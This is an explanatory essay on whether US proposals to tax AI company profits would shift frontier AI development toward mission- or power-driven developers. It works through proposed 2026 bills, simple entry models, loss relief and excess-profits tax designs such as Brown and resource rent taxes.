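# Whether taxing AI profits shifts the frontier toward ideologically driven private developers

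## The taxes proposed, the developers and the claim to be tested

A frontier developer is a private company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. They compete to be first, and their race effort is the money, computing power and staff they put into competing. During 2026, members of the US Congress proposed several new taxes on these companies and their suppliers, mostly to pay for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Most of the debate has been about how much the taxes would raise and who should get the money. A further question is who would still be building the technology afterwards.

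Some developers are in the business chiefly to make money. Others would give up a good deal of money to shape what advanced AI becomes. A tax on profit takes away something the first kind cares about more, so it might thin out the money-minded and leave the field to the committed. The claim has four links:

1. The tax lowers the after-tax return to racing.
2. Developers who race for profit leave, or never enter, more often than developers who race for something else.
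3. The developers who remain have stronger reasons to race than the ones who left.
4. They also respond less to economic incentives, so governments have a harder time steering them.

The first two links describe a selection effect, meaning a change in who takes part rather than in how each participant behaves. The last two describe what the remaining developers then do. The claim needs all four links, and each can fail separately. A profits tax may barely reduce the return to racing if the tax system also covers part of a company's losses. Profit-seekers may stay despite a lower return because the potential payoff is enormous, or ideologically committed developers may leave too because their investors want to be paid. A company with a mission may see reasons to slow down that a company seeking revenue does not. And a founder who doesn't care about dividends still has to buy chips and pay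 researchers, so a government can still act on that spending.

### What Congress has before it

Most of what politicians call an "AI tax" does not fall on profit. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, sorts the options by who pays them, from water fees on data centres to a tax on layoffs. Only two of the 34, a windfall profits tax and an increase in the ordinary corporate income tax, fall directly on a company's profit. A few more tax profit indirectly, for instance by withdrawing deductions or taxing shareholders' capital gains.

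A profits tax is a tax on a company's revenue less its deductible costs. The US corporate income tax, at 21%, is one example. An excess-profits tax applies only to profit above the minimum return investors would accept. Economists also call it a rent tax, and politicians call it a windfall tax. Suppose investors put $10 billion into a company that earns $1.5 billion a year, and they would have invested for a return of $1 billion a year. The ordinary tax applies to the whole $1.5 billion, while the excess-profits tax applies only to the $500 million above that minimum return.

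One bill with a tax of this second type is the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced in September 2026. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), it would create separate taxes on digital advertising revenue, AI usage and the "excess profits" of AI firms, and pay the proceeds into a fund for workers. An earlier version of the plan left the mechanism open; the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, noted that it only suggested taxing the industry's profits or revenues, among other options. The tax columnist Leahey (2026) pointed out that the usage tax prices "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data. This base does not depend on whether the company doing the processing makes money.

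An excess-profits tax is appealing because, in principle, taxing a true windfall leaves the investment behind it intact, as Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*. They add that such windfalls are hard to capture in today's tax system and that significant revenue may be years away. The tax's effects therefore depend heavily on how a law measures "excess".

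A developer can owe a revenue or token tax even when it loses money. A token is a small unit of data, often a piece of a word, that AI companies use to measure and bill for what their models read and write. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in the House, would tax either the value of a company's tokens or its revenue from AI services, whichever brings in more. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the starting rates as 2% on tokens and 3% on revenue while unemployment is at or below 5%, with both rising as unemployment rises. A developer with $10 billion of AI revenue and $12 billion of costs would owe no profits tax, but it would owe $300 million under the revenue branch of Casar's bill at the 3% rate.

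Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, class a token tax with excise and consumption taxes for this sort of reason. They also see a practical weakness in the tax, because each company defines its own tokens, the same prompt can yield different counts on different models, and a company can change its measure over time. Casar's revenue alternative seems to partly address this, since it sets a floor that does not depend on how companies count tokens.

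A compute tax would fall on the processing power used to train models, and Gordon and Patel note that its base would shrink as training became more efficient. The bills would mostly tax data centres instead. In *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Leddy describes one from Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon that would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies about 176 billion taxable kilowatt-hours. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a similar fee on electricity.

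Senator Ron Wyden's plan would introduce a tax on the gross receipts of data-centre operators and end several tax breaks for data centres, including bonus depreciation, which lets a business deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year it buys it. Senator Mark Warner has a bill that also targets bonus depreciation. Withdrawing the deduction would not create a new tax, but companies would pay the existing profits tax sooner, so this part of the two proposals belongs with the profits taxes, although nobody presents it that way.

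Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* is the most radical proposal and the hardest to classify. It would make AI companies pay a tax in newly issued shares until the Treasury held 50% of the equity. A company with 1,000 shares outstanding would have to issue another 1,000 to the Treasury, which would reduce its existing owners' stake from 100% to 50%. If it later issued 100 shares to raise money or pay employees, it would owe the Treasury 100 more. The tax would apply once a company's gross receipts from AI activities passed $200 million. According to a summary of the bill, companies now too small to owe the tax would owe it when they reached that size.

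Sanders told the Senate that the tax would fall "not on the profits" of the companies but on their stock, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. That is accurate about both the legal form and the timing, since even a company deep in losses would owe its shares in full. For an owner who looks ahead, though, the result resembles a 50% tax on every future dividend. Unlike a profits tax, it would also transfer voting power, which matters to anyone racing for influence. A public commission would use its votes to put representatives on each board, with a legal mandate to pursue worker welfare and public safety even against the company's financial interests.

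| Proposal | What it falls on | Is it a profits tax? | Stage | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kelly, Make AI Work for Americans Act | Excess profits of AI firms; digital advertising revenue; AI usage | One of the three taxes is | Senate bill since 24 September 2026; no co-sponsors at that point | Roll Call |
| Casar, H.R. 10044 | Token value or AI revenue | No | House bill since 6 August 2026; in committee | U.S. Congress |
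| Sanders, S. 4825 | Company stock | No, though it takes half of future dividends | Senate bill since June 2026; no co-sponsors by late September | Roll Call |
| Wyden white paper | Data-centre gross receipts; data-centre tax breaks | The receipts tax is not; the lost deductions raise taxable profit | Staff paper of 6 August 2026, open to comment until 31 August | Leddy |
| Warner, S. 5054 | Bonus depreciation for data centres | It changes the base of the existing one | Senate bill since July 2026 | Leddy |
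| Salinas, H.R. 10102 | Data-centre electricity | No | House bill since August 2026 | Leddy |
| Warren | Data-centre electricity | No | Announced plan | Wamhoff and colleagues |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. A tax on AI profits is therefore still a prospect, and it could come through a general tax. Several economists who dislike the special levies, and who agree on little else in tax policy, would rather tax capital or profits in general. Gordon and Patel want heavier taxation of all capital income. Wamhoff and colleagues discuss closing the routes large corporations use to move profit offshore. The Tax Foundation's analysts, who oppose taking bonus depreciation away from data centres, argue (in Leddy's account) that taxing the resulting profits is a better way to capture the gains from AI. If Congress does tax AI profits heavily,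 it seems at least as likely to do so by raising the rate or tightening the base of the ordinary corporate tax as by passing Kelly's bill.

### Who would pay a profits tax today

A tax on AI profits would currently collect nothing from the companies most people have in mind. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia do make very large profits from selling AI infrastructure and from products that distribute AI.

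Even those five pay less than the headline rate. Ramzanali counts them among the six US public companies with the largest federal tax breaks, which totaled $75 billion in 2025, and cites effective federal rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon. This is partly because of bonus depreciation, which lets a company that buys tens of billions of dollars' worth of servers deduct the full price from its taxable profits immediately.

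Journalists who covered Anthropic's 2026 securities filing reported positive cash flow for the first half of the year. That report and Ramzanali's "not profitable" can both be true, because cash flow, accounting profit and taxable profit are calculated differently. A developer might collect $15 billion from customers, spend $9 billion on salaries, electricity and rented computing, and buy $10 billion of servers that will last five years. Its cash flow would be minus $4 billion. In its accounts, it would spread the cost of the servers over five years, at $2 billion a year, and report a profit of $4 billion. For tax, it would deduct all $10 billion immediately and report a loss of $4 billion.

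Suppose the company buys no servers the next year and everything else stays the same. Cash flow before tax is plus $6 billion and accounting profit is still $4 billion. Taxable profit is only $2 billion, because the company deducts the loss carried forward from the previous year. A tax system's loss relief is the extent to which it gives back the tax value of losses in this way, now or later. Share-based pay also makes profit differ from cash flow, since it is a cost that uses no cash. So a developer can have positive cash flow and still owe no tax, and a young company with years of past losses may owe little for some time after it becomes profitable.

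A profits tax passed now would affect the plans of loss-making developers even before they owed any tax. Investors are putting tens of billions into OpenAI and Anthropic for profits they expect in the 2030s, and a tax they expect to last would reduce those profits. Because these developers are losing money now, the old technology giants would pay the tax first, on profits that come largely from advertising, cloud services and chips.

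Any tax on "AI firms" has to define what counts as the AI business. Google is a frontier developer inside an advertising company, so a tax on Alphabet's whole profit would fall far more on search advertising than on AI. If the tax covered only the AI business, someone would have to decide how much of a search page's revenue came from the AI summary at the top. Sanders's bill deals with this by requiring companies to split their AI operations from everything else within 90 days.

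### Money and other motives

A tax can sort developers by motive only if their motives differ. A developer's controllers are the people who decide whether it trains the next model. A developer is profit-seeking if its controllers take part only if they expect to make money, and ideologically driven if they would give up profit to shape or win the development of advanced AI. The term "ideologically driven" is a bit loose, since it covers four motives that have little in common.

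A mission is a purpose the company means to serve, such as making the technology safe or using it to cure disease. How much a mission favours speed often depends on rivals. For example, the case for hurrying to build AI carefully is much stronger if someone careless is close behind. People who hold a belief about AI's destiny think that machines more capable than humans are bound to come, or ought to, and that helping them arrive is worth doing for its own sake. They get much of what they want even if another company finishes first. Prestige and power go almost entirely to the winner. Power here means control over what the most capable systems do and who may use them, and people who want it have the most to fear from coming second. All four motives could keep a developer in the race after the money has gone. The phrase "stronger reasons to race" covers them all, but they do not push equally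 hard towards speed.

Hardly any developer is driven purely by ideology or purely by profit. OpenAI and Anthropic both profess a mission and sell subscriptions, and each would say the revenue pays for the mission. According to the findings at the start of Sanders's bill, OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Anthropic has proposed a sovereign wealth fund. These proposals suggest that the companies care about more than their shareholders, but only weakly, because a proposal earns goodwill and takes no money from a company until a legislature acts on it. Osmonbekov reports that neither company answered when Fortune asked whether it supported the taxes and public-ownership plans before Congress.

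Since motives come mixed, it is more useful to ask how much the non-monetary part is worth than to sort companies into two bins. A simple entry condition does this. A developer enters the race if

pR − C + b ≥ 0

where p is its chance of success, R the revenue it would earn on success, C the cost of taking part and b the non-monetary value, which is what taking part or winning is worth to its controllers beyond money, expressed in money. C includes the return investors could have had elsewhere. Where part of b depends on winning, as prestige does, b already allows for the chance of losing.

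Suppose a developer has a one-in-ten chance of earning $1 trillion and must spend $80 billion to try. Then pR is $100 billion, the expected gain is $20 billion, and the developer enters even if b is zero. If success would bring only $600 billion, pR falls to $60 billion and the venture loses $20 billion on average. A developer interested only in profit then stays out, but one whose controllers value their place in the race at $20 billion or more still enters. In principle, b can also be negative for someone who thinks building such systems is wrong and would need to be paid to join.

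The condition also applies to a company deciding whether to stay in the race, except that only its remaining costs count, because it cannot recover the part of C it has already spent. It is therefore harder to drive out an existing developer than to deter a new one, whatever the developer's motives.

It treats controllers as indifferent to risk, although people betting a whole company may not be. It assumes that one set of people decides, although founders may feel all of b and their investors none of it. It also treats p as fixed, although one developer's chances depend on who else is competing. If three equally matched developers compete for $300 billion, each can expect $100 billion before costs. If one drops out, the other two can expect $150 billion each, so every departure gives the remaining profit-seekers more reason to stay.

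## The case that a profits tax leaves the most committed developers in the race

The argument that a profits tax would leave frontier AI to its most committed developers draws mostly on work that isn't about AI. The economics comes from work on monopolies and company managers in the 1950s and 1960s, and the politics is older still. The closest text about AI itself reaches the opposite conclusion. *Reducing profit motivations in AI development*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes taxing AI profits at rates from 20% to above 80% so that less money goes into the technology. The post says other pressures would probably remain, such as researchers' wish for high-profile publications, but would probably be considerably weaker than the pull of profit. The proposal also exempts non-profit research, so the tax itself would favor motives other than profit.

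In both the post and the borrowed argument, a heavy tax would push out people who are in AI for the money, but the two differ on whether those who remain would cause fewer problems for everyone else.

### Who leaves when losses get no relief

Suppose a developer must spend C = $10 billion for a one-in-five chance of earning R = $60 billion. Its expected revenue is 0.2 × $60 billion = $12 billion, so its expected profit is $2 billion, and it enters even if b, the non-monetary value of taking part, is zero.

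Now suppose a government taxes profits at 40% and gives nothing back to companies that lose money. If the developer succeeds, it has a taxable profit of 50 and owes 20. It succeeds one time in five, so its expected tax is 0.2 × 20 = 4. That turns an expected profit of 2 into an expected loss of 2, and a profit-seeking developer leaves. A developer with b = 3 stays, because its expected gain falls from 5 to 1 but is still positive.

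A 40% tax can take twice the expected profit because the government takes its share of the profit of 50 when the developer wins but bears none of the loss of 10 when it fails, which happens four times out of five. If the government also refunded 40% of every loss, the expected tax would fall to 0.8 and the profit-seeker would stay.

Without loss relief, the entry condition becomes

pR − C − tp(R − C) + b ≥ 0

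where t is the tax rate. Solving for t gives the highest rate a developer will put up with:

t = (pR − C + b) / p(R − C)

This is 2/10, or 20%, for the profit-seeker and 5/10, or 50%, for the developer with b = 3. A rate between the two drives out the profit-seeker while the other developer stays. A rate above 50% drives out both and leaves only developers with a larger b, so by this argument a higher tax leaves a more zealous group of developers.

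The effect is stronger when success is less likely. Suppose the cost is still 10 and the expected revenue 12, so the expected profit before tax is 2. If the developer has an 80% chance of earning 15, the expected tax is 1.6, and a profit-seeker stays. If it has a 5% chance of earning 240, the expected tax is 4.6, and a profit-seeker leaves. Building frontier AI is much more like the second venture, so a tax that ignores losses would burden it more than a supermarket chain with the same average profit.

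The profit-seekers would not all leave at once, though, because each departure improves the odds for the rest. Suppose five identical developers compete for the same 60 and only one can win. If a 40% tax drives one profit-seeker out, the other four each have a one-in-four chance of winning. Their expected profit before tax rises to 5, which equals their expected tax (0.4 × 0.25 × 50), so they break even. If one of the original five was ideologically driven and stayed, that developer's share of the field rises from a fifth to a quarter. At a rate of 80%, only two developers can break even, and the ideologically driven one is half the field. In this example, the tax does shift the field toward ideologically driven developers, but the shift is large only when the rate is very high.

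Loss relief also depends on whether a company has other profits. Google can normally deduct the cost of a failed AI project from its advertising profits straight away, but a stand-alone company that fails may never have a profit to deduct its costs from. A general profits tax therefore falls more heavily on a company like OpenAI or Anthropic than on Google or Meta, whatever their controllers want. Since OpenAI and Anthropic are the ones that profess a mission, the tax could have the opposite effect to the one the argument predicts, unless their b is large enough to offset the disadvantage. A tax that covered only AI profits, and did not let companies set AI losses against other income, would remove Google's advantage.

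### What controllers do with profit they cannot keep

A tax can also change how a company behaves if it stays. Alchian and Kessel (1962) worked out the mechanism in *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money* while trying to explain why monopolies had a reputation for stodgy management and comfortable working conditions. Standard theory gave no reason for this, because a monopoly that wastes money should be worth more to a buyer who would stop the waste, and in a free market for companies such a buyer ought to appear.

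Their answer starts from the idea that people in business want things besides money, such as esteem, ease and pleasant colleagues, and choose more of them when they have to give up less money to get them. Their main example comes from the economist Gary Becker's work on employers who discriminate against black workers. Such an employer may know that the prejudice reduces profits and accept the loss in order to have the workforce they prefer. Market pressure need not end this, just as it doesn't stop people from buying expensive cars.

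This left a puzzle, because Becker's data showed more discrimination among monopolies than among competitive firms. Alchian and Kessel argued that monopolists discriminated more because it cost them less money, and saw no reason to think they were more prejudiced than other people.

If a regulator limits an electricity company's return to about 6%, it will make the company cut its prices whenever it could earn more, so the owners never receive the extra money. A manager who saves $100,000 by hiring equally good but less congenial staff therefore does nothing for the owners, while the owner of a competitive firm would keep the savings. Alchian and Kessel wrote that "inefficiency" is "a free good" in the regulated company. They expected such companies to have thicker rugs and bigger expense accounts, give more to science and education, and reinvest more in whatever raised the manager's standing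 in the community. They thought the same logic applied to non-profit organisations and to any large company afraid that high profits would attract the attention of antitrust authorities.

This might carry over to AI. If the people who control a developer cannot take its profits for themselves, they might spend them on being the ones who build the most capable system in the world.

The evidence in the paper is thin. Alchian and Kessel used a survey of 352 Harvard Business School graduates, of whom 36% were Jewish. In the two groups of industries they counted as relatively monopolised (finance, and transport and utilities), the share was under 18%, a gap that would arise by chance less than once in 2,000 tries. The economist Martin Bronfenbrenner, in a comment published with the paper, pointed out that they had tested only one of their many predictions. The share would also be lower if banks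 and utilities were more prejudiced, regardless of how regulators treated their profits. The survey also covers only hiring, so it is indirect evidence about how hard companies compete.

A profits cap also differs from a percentage tax. Under a binding cap, the owners lose nothing when the company spends another dollar on prestige. Under a 40% tax, a profitable company that deducts the dollar saves 40 cents of tax, so its owners lose 60 cents. Becker, who also commented on the paper, extended the argument to taxes himself, noting that an ordinary income tax encourages all earners to take more of their reward as "psychic income", since the government cannot tax that. The mechanism therefore still operates under a tax, but more weakly than under a cap.

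For a purely commercial project, an after-tax cost of 60 cents per dollar spent changes little, because the government will later take 40% of whatever the project earns. The discount matters when the spending brings an untaxed reward, such as the glory of being first.

The discount is much smaller for a developer that is losing money and has no loss relief. In the earlier example, an extra dollar of spending saves 40 cents of tax only if the developer succeeds, which happens one time in five, so the expected saving is 8 cents and the dollar costs 92. The two halves of the argument therefore apply to different companies. Unrelieved losses could push out a company like OpenAI, while discounted spending on prestige tempts a company like Google, which already has large profits to deduct it from.

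Alchian and Kessel also describe two effects of a cap that would slow a race. A company that cannot keep the gains from expanding, but still bears the losses if it expands too far, will tend to wait until demand exists. They expected this to cause shortages of utility services. A company earning less than its cap also has a strong incentive to control its costs, since its owners keep what it saves. Today's loss-making developers would be far below any cap a legislature is likely to set.

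Becker's comment gives a way to measure how much controllers value things other than money. He imagines a monopoly with $100 of capital that could earn $10 a year but is allowed to pay its owners only $5, and whose owners get another $3 worth of satisfaction from running it. If investors elsewhere earn 5%, someone who shared those tastes would pay $160 for the company, since $8 is 5% of $160. The cash return on that price is only about 3%, and the missing two percentage points measure the non-monetary part. One could in principle look for b in the same way, by asking whether people pay more for control of a developer than its expected profits justify, but nobody knows those profits well enough to do this.

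### Managers, staff and a tax on profit

The economist Oliver Williamson built a formal model of similar behaviour in the early 1960s and returned to it in *Managerial Discretion Models* (1972). His managers run a company they do not own. They like having a large staff, perks and money to invest as they please, but they must earn enough to keep the shareholders quiet. Academistan, an economics study site, gives a simplified version without the perks, in which managers maximise

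U = f[S, (1 − t)π − π₀]

Here S is spending on staff, π is profit before tax and π₀ is the minimum after-tax profit that shareholders will accept. The second term is the "discretionary profit" left for managers to invest as they like. Once the company has all the staff it can profitably use, spending another dollar on staff reduces pre-tax profit by a dollar but reduces discretionary profit by only 1 − t dollars.

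A higher tax rate makes staff cheaper relative to discretionary profit, and it also leaves managers with less money. The economist Fritz Machlup, in *Theories of the Firm* (1967), noted that a change in the corporate income tax has both effects. He thought a model that included managers' preferences was the right tool for predicting the short-run effects of a profits tax or an excess-profits tax, but did not expect it to give simple answers.

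To see why, suppose a company could make a profit of 100 if its managers hired only the staff it needs, and its shareholders insist on 20 after tax. Let S now stand for spending on surplus staff only, and D for discretionary profit.

| What managers maximise | Tax rate | Surplus staff (S) | Discretionary profit (D) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ln S + ln D | 0% | 40 | 40 |
| ln S + ln D | 40% | 33 | 20 |
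| √S + √D | 0% | 40 | 40 |
| √S + √D | 40% | 42 | 15 |

With logarithmic preferences, the tax makes managers cut surplus staff from 40 to 33. With square-root preferences, which describe managers who swap more readily between staff and discretionary profit, it makes them raise surplus staff slightly, to 42. In both cases staff rises relative to discretionary profit, but whether managers hire more people depends on their preferences. So Williamson's model supports the claim that a profits tax shifts a company towards what its managers enjoy, but it doesn't show that they would spend more on it.

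Some of that spending could go into racing, since a developer that hires extra researchers for prestige adds to its race effort, unlike one that buys rugs. Machlup also suspected that some of the most serious departures from profit-seeking came from high-mindedness. Many executives of large corporations, he wrote, were "cocksure of their ability to know what is in the national interest", and he believed that much of the profit from restricted competition went to causes they thought worthy. That description fits a developer with a mission fairly well. But he saw no way to predict what such people would spend the money on, and the same is true in AI, where a founder might order a larger training run or double the safety team.

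Others might relax. Alchian and Kessel quote the economist John Hicks, who wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". If a tax led the people who run AI companies to take more of their reward as comfort, they would race less.

Machlup adds that managers can put their own aims ahead of profit only if no newcomers are likely to enter and no rival is trying to take their customers. Otherwise the company needs the highest profit it can get to survive. Frontier AI developers seem to fail this condition because they face new entrants and aggressive rivals. If the people who control them do have room to follow their own purposes, that is mostly because investors are willing to wait for returns.

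### Money-making as the safer passion

The argument also has to explain why it would be bad to have fewer people in AI for the money, and here it draws on the much older idea that the desire for gain can restrain more dangerous desires. Albert Hirschman's *The Passions and the Interests* (1977) is a history of that idea. It focuses on writers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries who worried about what rulers did in pursuit of power and glory. Moral instruction had not stopped the rulers, so some of these writers proposed setting one passion against another. Avarice, under the politer name of "interest", seemed a good candidate because people who pursue gain are fairly predictable, have something to lose, and can be bargained with. Montesquieu thought it fortunate that people whose passions tempt them to be wicked often have an interest in behaving well.

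Applied to AI, this supports the claim that governments would find it harder to steer the developers who remain. A company that wants money will respond to a fine or a subsidy, but one whose founder expects to bring about a new era of history may treat the fine as a running cost. On this view, a heavy profits tax removes profit, which is one of the few things a government can threaten to take away.

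Hirschman was describing a forgotten hope, though, and the writers he studied were mostly guessing about a commercial society that did not yet exist. They were also thinking of princes, who could start wars without raising money from investors.

The best-known modern version of this idea is in the last chapter of Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). Keynes argues that the chance to get rich can divert dangerous people into fairly harmless activity. Without it, they might turn to cruelty or to "the reckless pursuit of personal power and authority". He would rather see a man "tyrannise over his bank balance than over his fellow-citizens". An opponent of taxing AI profits could cite this argument.

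Keynes wanted to keep the profit motive and also to tax it. He thought money-making did not need such high prizes, and wrote that "much lower stakes will serve the purpose equally well" once the players have got used to them. A few pages later he favours direct taxes that would put the talents of financiers and entrepreneurs at the service of the community on reasonable terms. He was sure that such people were "so fond of their craft" that they would work for much less.

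The fondness for one's craft that Keynes described is a non-monetary benefit, so it counts as part of b. If nearly every entrepreneur has some, a tax will separate committed developers from profit-seekers less sharply than the example suggested. A supposed profit-seeker who valued the pleasure of building AI at just 2 would keep building it under the 40% tax.

His reassurance is limited because he was thinking mainly of what it takes to make a person work. People may well get used to earning less, but a data centre costs the same however much its owner enjoys the business. If the prize in the example fell from 60 to 6, it would no longer cover the cost of 10, even for a developer certain to win. Lower stakes can keep money-minded developers in the race only if the tax leaves enough to pay for the chips and the capital.

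Money and power are also less clearly alternatives in AI than in most industries. Keynes knew the objection that wealth is just a means to power, and he replied that "sometimes at least" it is a substitute. But an AI developer that earns more can buy more computing power, and the company that makes the most money from advanced AI might also have the most control over it. A profit-seeker who wins could end up with much the same power as someone who wanted power from the start.

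Profit-seekers also race hard, especially when the prize is large. In the original example, winning rather than losing is worth 60 to a profit-seeking developer before the tax and 40 after it, because a winner owes 20. Suppose the developer with b = 3 gets that value only by winning. Since its chance of winning is one in five, it must value victory at 15 beyond the money. Winning is therefore worth 75 to it before the tax and 55 after. It stays in the race when the profit-seeker leaves, but it then has less to gain from winning (55) than the profit-seeker had before the tax (60).

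The remaining developer would be more eager to race only if its b were above 4, so that winning was worth more than 20 to it apart from the money. This could easily be true of people who want power or prestige. It is less likely for people who mainly want advanced AI to exist, since they might accept a heavy tax and keep working for decades without hurrying.

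## The case that a tax on excess profits drives nobody out

The profit-seeker in the earlier example left because the government took 40% of its profit if it won and covered none of its loss if it failed. Economists have long known that a tax can avoid this by taking a fixed share of every profit and covering the same share of every loss. Such a tax turns an expected profit of pR − C into (1 − t)(pR − C), which is positive whenever pR − C is, at any rate t below 100%. A venture worth undertaking before the tax is therefore still worth undertaking after it, so a profit-seeking developer has no reason to leave.

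### A government that shares the costs

The economist E. Cary Brown described the simplest tax of this kind in 1948. The government takes a share of a company's cash receipts and pays the same share of its cash spending. Equipment counts in full in the year the company buys it. If the company spends more than it takes in, the government pays it that share of the difference. The company cannot deduct interest, because the government has already paid its share of whatever the loan bought.

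Suppose again that a developer must spend C = 10 for a one-in-five chance of earning R = 60. Under a 40% Brown tax, the government pays 4 of the 10 and the developer pays 6. If the developer wins, the government takes 24 and the developer keeps 36. The developer's expected revenue is 0.2 × 36 = 7.2, so its expected profit is 7.2 − 6 = 1.2. This is 60% of the 2 it would expect without the tax, but it is still positive, so the developer stays.

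The owners make less money than they did before the tax, but they have also put in less. They still expect to get back $1.20 for every dollar they invest, even at a 90% tax rate.

The government is in effect a silent partner that buys 40% of every project at cost. Under Sanders's proposed tax in shares, the Treasury would instead get half of the company without paying for it. Owners about to spend 10 on the same project would bear the whole cost and keep half of the revenue, so they would expect to lose 4. Under a 50% Brown tax, they would expect a profit of 1.

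Sharing losses also matters to investors who dislike risk. Without a tax, the developer either loses 10 or gains 50. Under the 40% Brown tax, it either loses 6 or gains 30. Some investors who would not risk losing 10 will risk losing 6, so the tax could even bring a few cautious people into AI development.

### Taxing only the excess

Under a Brown tax, the government pays out money for years before it collects much, which few treasuries like. Governments that tax oil and minerals faced this problem early, since exploration is expensive and often finds nothing. In 1975 the economists Ross Garnaut and Anthony Clunies Ross proposed a resource rent tax, under which a company adds up its spending, with interest, and pays nothing until its receipts have covered the total. The interest compensates the company for having to wait to deduct its spending. At an interest rate of 10%, a deduction of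 10 that a company can't use for five years is worth only about 6.2 today. If the deduction grows by 10% a year, it reaches 16.1 after five years, which is worth 10 today.

Australia has taxed excess profits from petroleum at 40% since 1987. *Excess Profit Taxes* (Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon, 2022) reports that Australian companies carry their losses forward at the long-term government bond rate plus five percentage points.

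Interest does not help a company that never makes a profit, however. Norway handled this by refunding the tax value of oil companies' exploration losses. Lund (2015), in *Optimal resource rent taxation when nations are credit constrained*, concludes that a resource rent tax is neutral only if the state commits to treating profits and losses alike, with payouts where necessary. He doubts that many countries are able or willing to take on that risk.

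A government can also keep ordinary depreciation and let companies deduct a normal return on their capital. Hebous and his co-authors show why this works. Without a tax, a company keeps buying equipment until the last piece earns just enough to cover its depreciation, δ, and the return, r, that investors could get elsewhere. If a tax at rate t allows a deduction for δ but not for r, the last piece must earn δ + r/(1 − t). Suppose servers lose 20% of their value each year and investors want 6%. The servers must earn 26% a year without a tax and 30% under a 40% tax, so the company buys fewer of them. If the company can also deduct the 6%, the servers again need to earn only 26%, and the tax falls only on earnings above that.

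The American excess-profits taxes of the two world wars were roughly of this type. The 1918 version exempted $3,000 plus 8% of a company's capital, and the top rate in the 1940s reached 95%.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, apply the argument to AI. They consider an economy in which AI replaces so much human labour that governments can no longer rely on taxing wages. If a few AI companies dominate their markets, they may earn very large excess profits, or rents. Korinek and Lockwood write that governments could tax such rents at rates approaching 100% without discouraging investment, if they could identify the rents.

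They warn that the tax has to treat gains and losses alike, which is hard to do in practice, and that a high return on a risky investment may be a reward for taking the risk. They also do not consider using taxes to steer AI development or reduce its dangers. Their result covers how much people invest, but not whether the same people would be investing.

### The part of the reward that nobody taxes

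Korinek and Lockwood briefly discuss non-profit owners who would run advanced AI for humanity's benefit, but only to work out how much such owners should spend on people and how much they should reinvest. They do not ask how a tax would affect the decision to take part when an owner wants something besides money. The following algebra does ask this, and it comes from none of the works above. With full loss relief, a developer takes part if

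(1 − t)(pR − C) + b ≥ 0

The tax shrinks the money term but leaves b unchanged, because the government cannot tax a sense of mission. Rearranging the condition shows that the developer will accept an expected loss, C − pR, of up to b/(1 − t), compared with b without the tax.

Suppose success brings 40 instead of 60. Expected revenue is then 8 and the expected loss is 2. Without the tax, a developer with b = 1.5 stays out, because it expects to lose 2 for something worth 1.5 to it. Under a 40% tax with full relief, the government bears 0.8 of the expected loss and the developer bears 1.2. The developer's expected gain is 0.6 × −2 + 1.5 = +0.3, so it enters. A profit-seeker stays out of this project with or without the tax.

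So the tax is neutral among profit-seekers, but it shifts the mix of developers towards those driven by a cause, because it subsidises people who are willing to lose money. At today's 21% rate the effect would be modest, since a developer prepared to lose $1 billion for its cause would accept an expected loss of about $1.27 billion. At 50% the figure is $2 billion and at 90% it is $10 billion. The problem is therefore worst at the very high rates that are harmless in Korinek and Lockwood's analysis. At 85%, the developer with b = 1.5 would spend 10 on a project with no prospect of revenue, because its own share of the bill would be 1.5.

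The newcomers could also crowd out some profit-seekers. Suppose six identical developers each spend 10 to compete for 60 and break even. A seventh would expect to win 60/7, or roughly 8.6, and so lose about 1.4. If its b is 1, it stays out before the tax. Under a 40% tax with full relief for losses, its expected loss falls below 0.9, so it enters. All seven now expect to lose money, and one of the profit-seekers is likely to drop out when it next has to pay for a new model. This assumes the newcomer expects the other six to stay. A bolder one might have entered even without the tax, hoping to drive somebody out.

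In the same formula, developers with scruples about building such systems have a negative b. With b = −1.5, the original project is worth 2 − 1.5 = +0.5 before the tax and 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3 after it. Even a perfectly designed tax would drive this developer out, because it takes part of the money that outweighed the developer's reluctance but leaves the reluctance unchanged. If the field lost its reluctant members and gained some enthusiasts, it would move in the direction critics fear, even if the tax drove out no pure profit-seekers.

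How often this would happen depends on how many people are close to the margin. A developer whose b is far above any likely loss would race with or without the subsidy, and most people who care about AI's future could not pay even 60% of the cost of a frontier model. The result also depends on whether the government shares the losses in practice.

### What American law gives back

For a company with plenty of other profit, the US corporate tax is already fairly close to Brown's. Bonus depreciation lets the company deduct the cost of servers at once. Since 2025 it can again do the same for research it carries out in the United States, which for a few years it had to deduct over five years. If Google spends $10 billion on servers and researchers, it can save up to $2.1 billion in tax almost immediately at the 21% rate.

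The match with Brown's tax is not exact. Companies must spread deductions for the cost of a data centre's shell over 39 years, and for research done abroad over 15. But they can also deduct much of their interest, which Brown's tax would not allow. Korinek and Lockwood note that combining fast deductions with interest deductions can push the effective tax rate on debt-financed investment below zero, which turns the tax into a subsidy.

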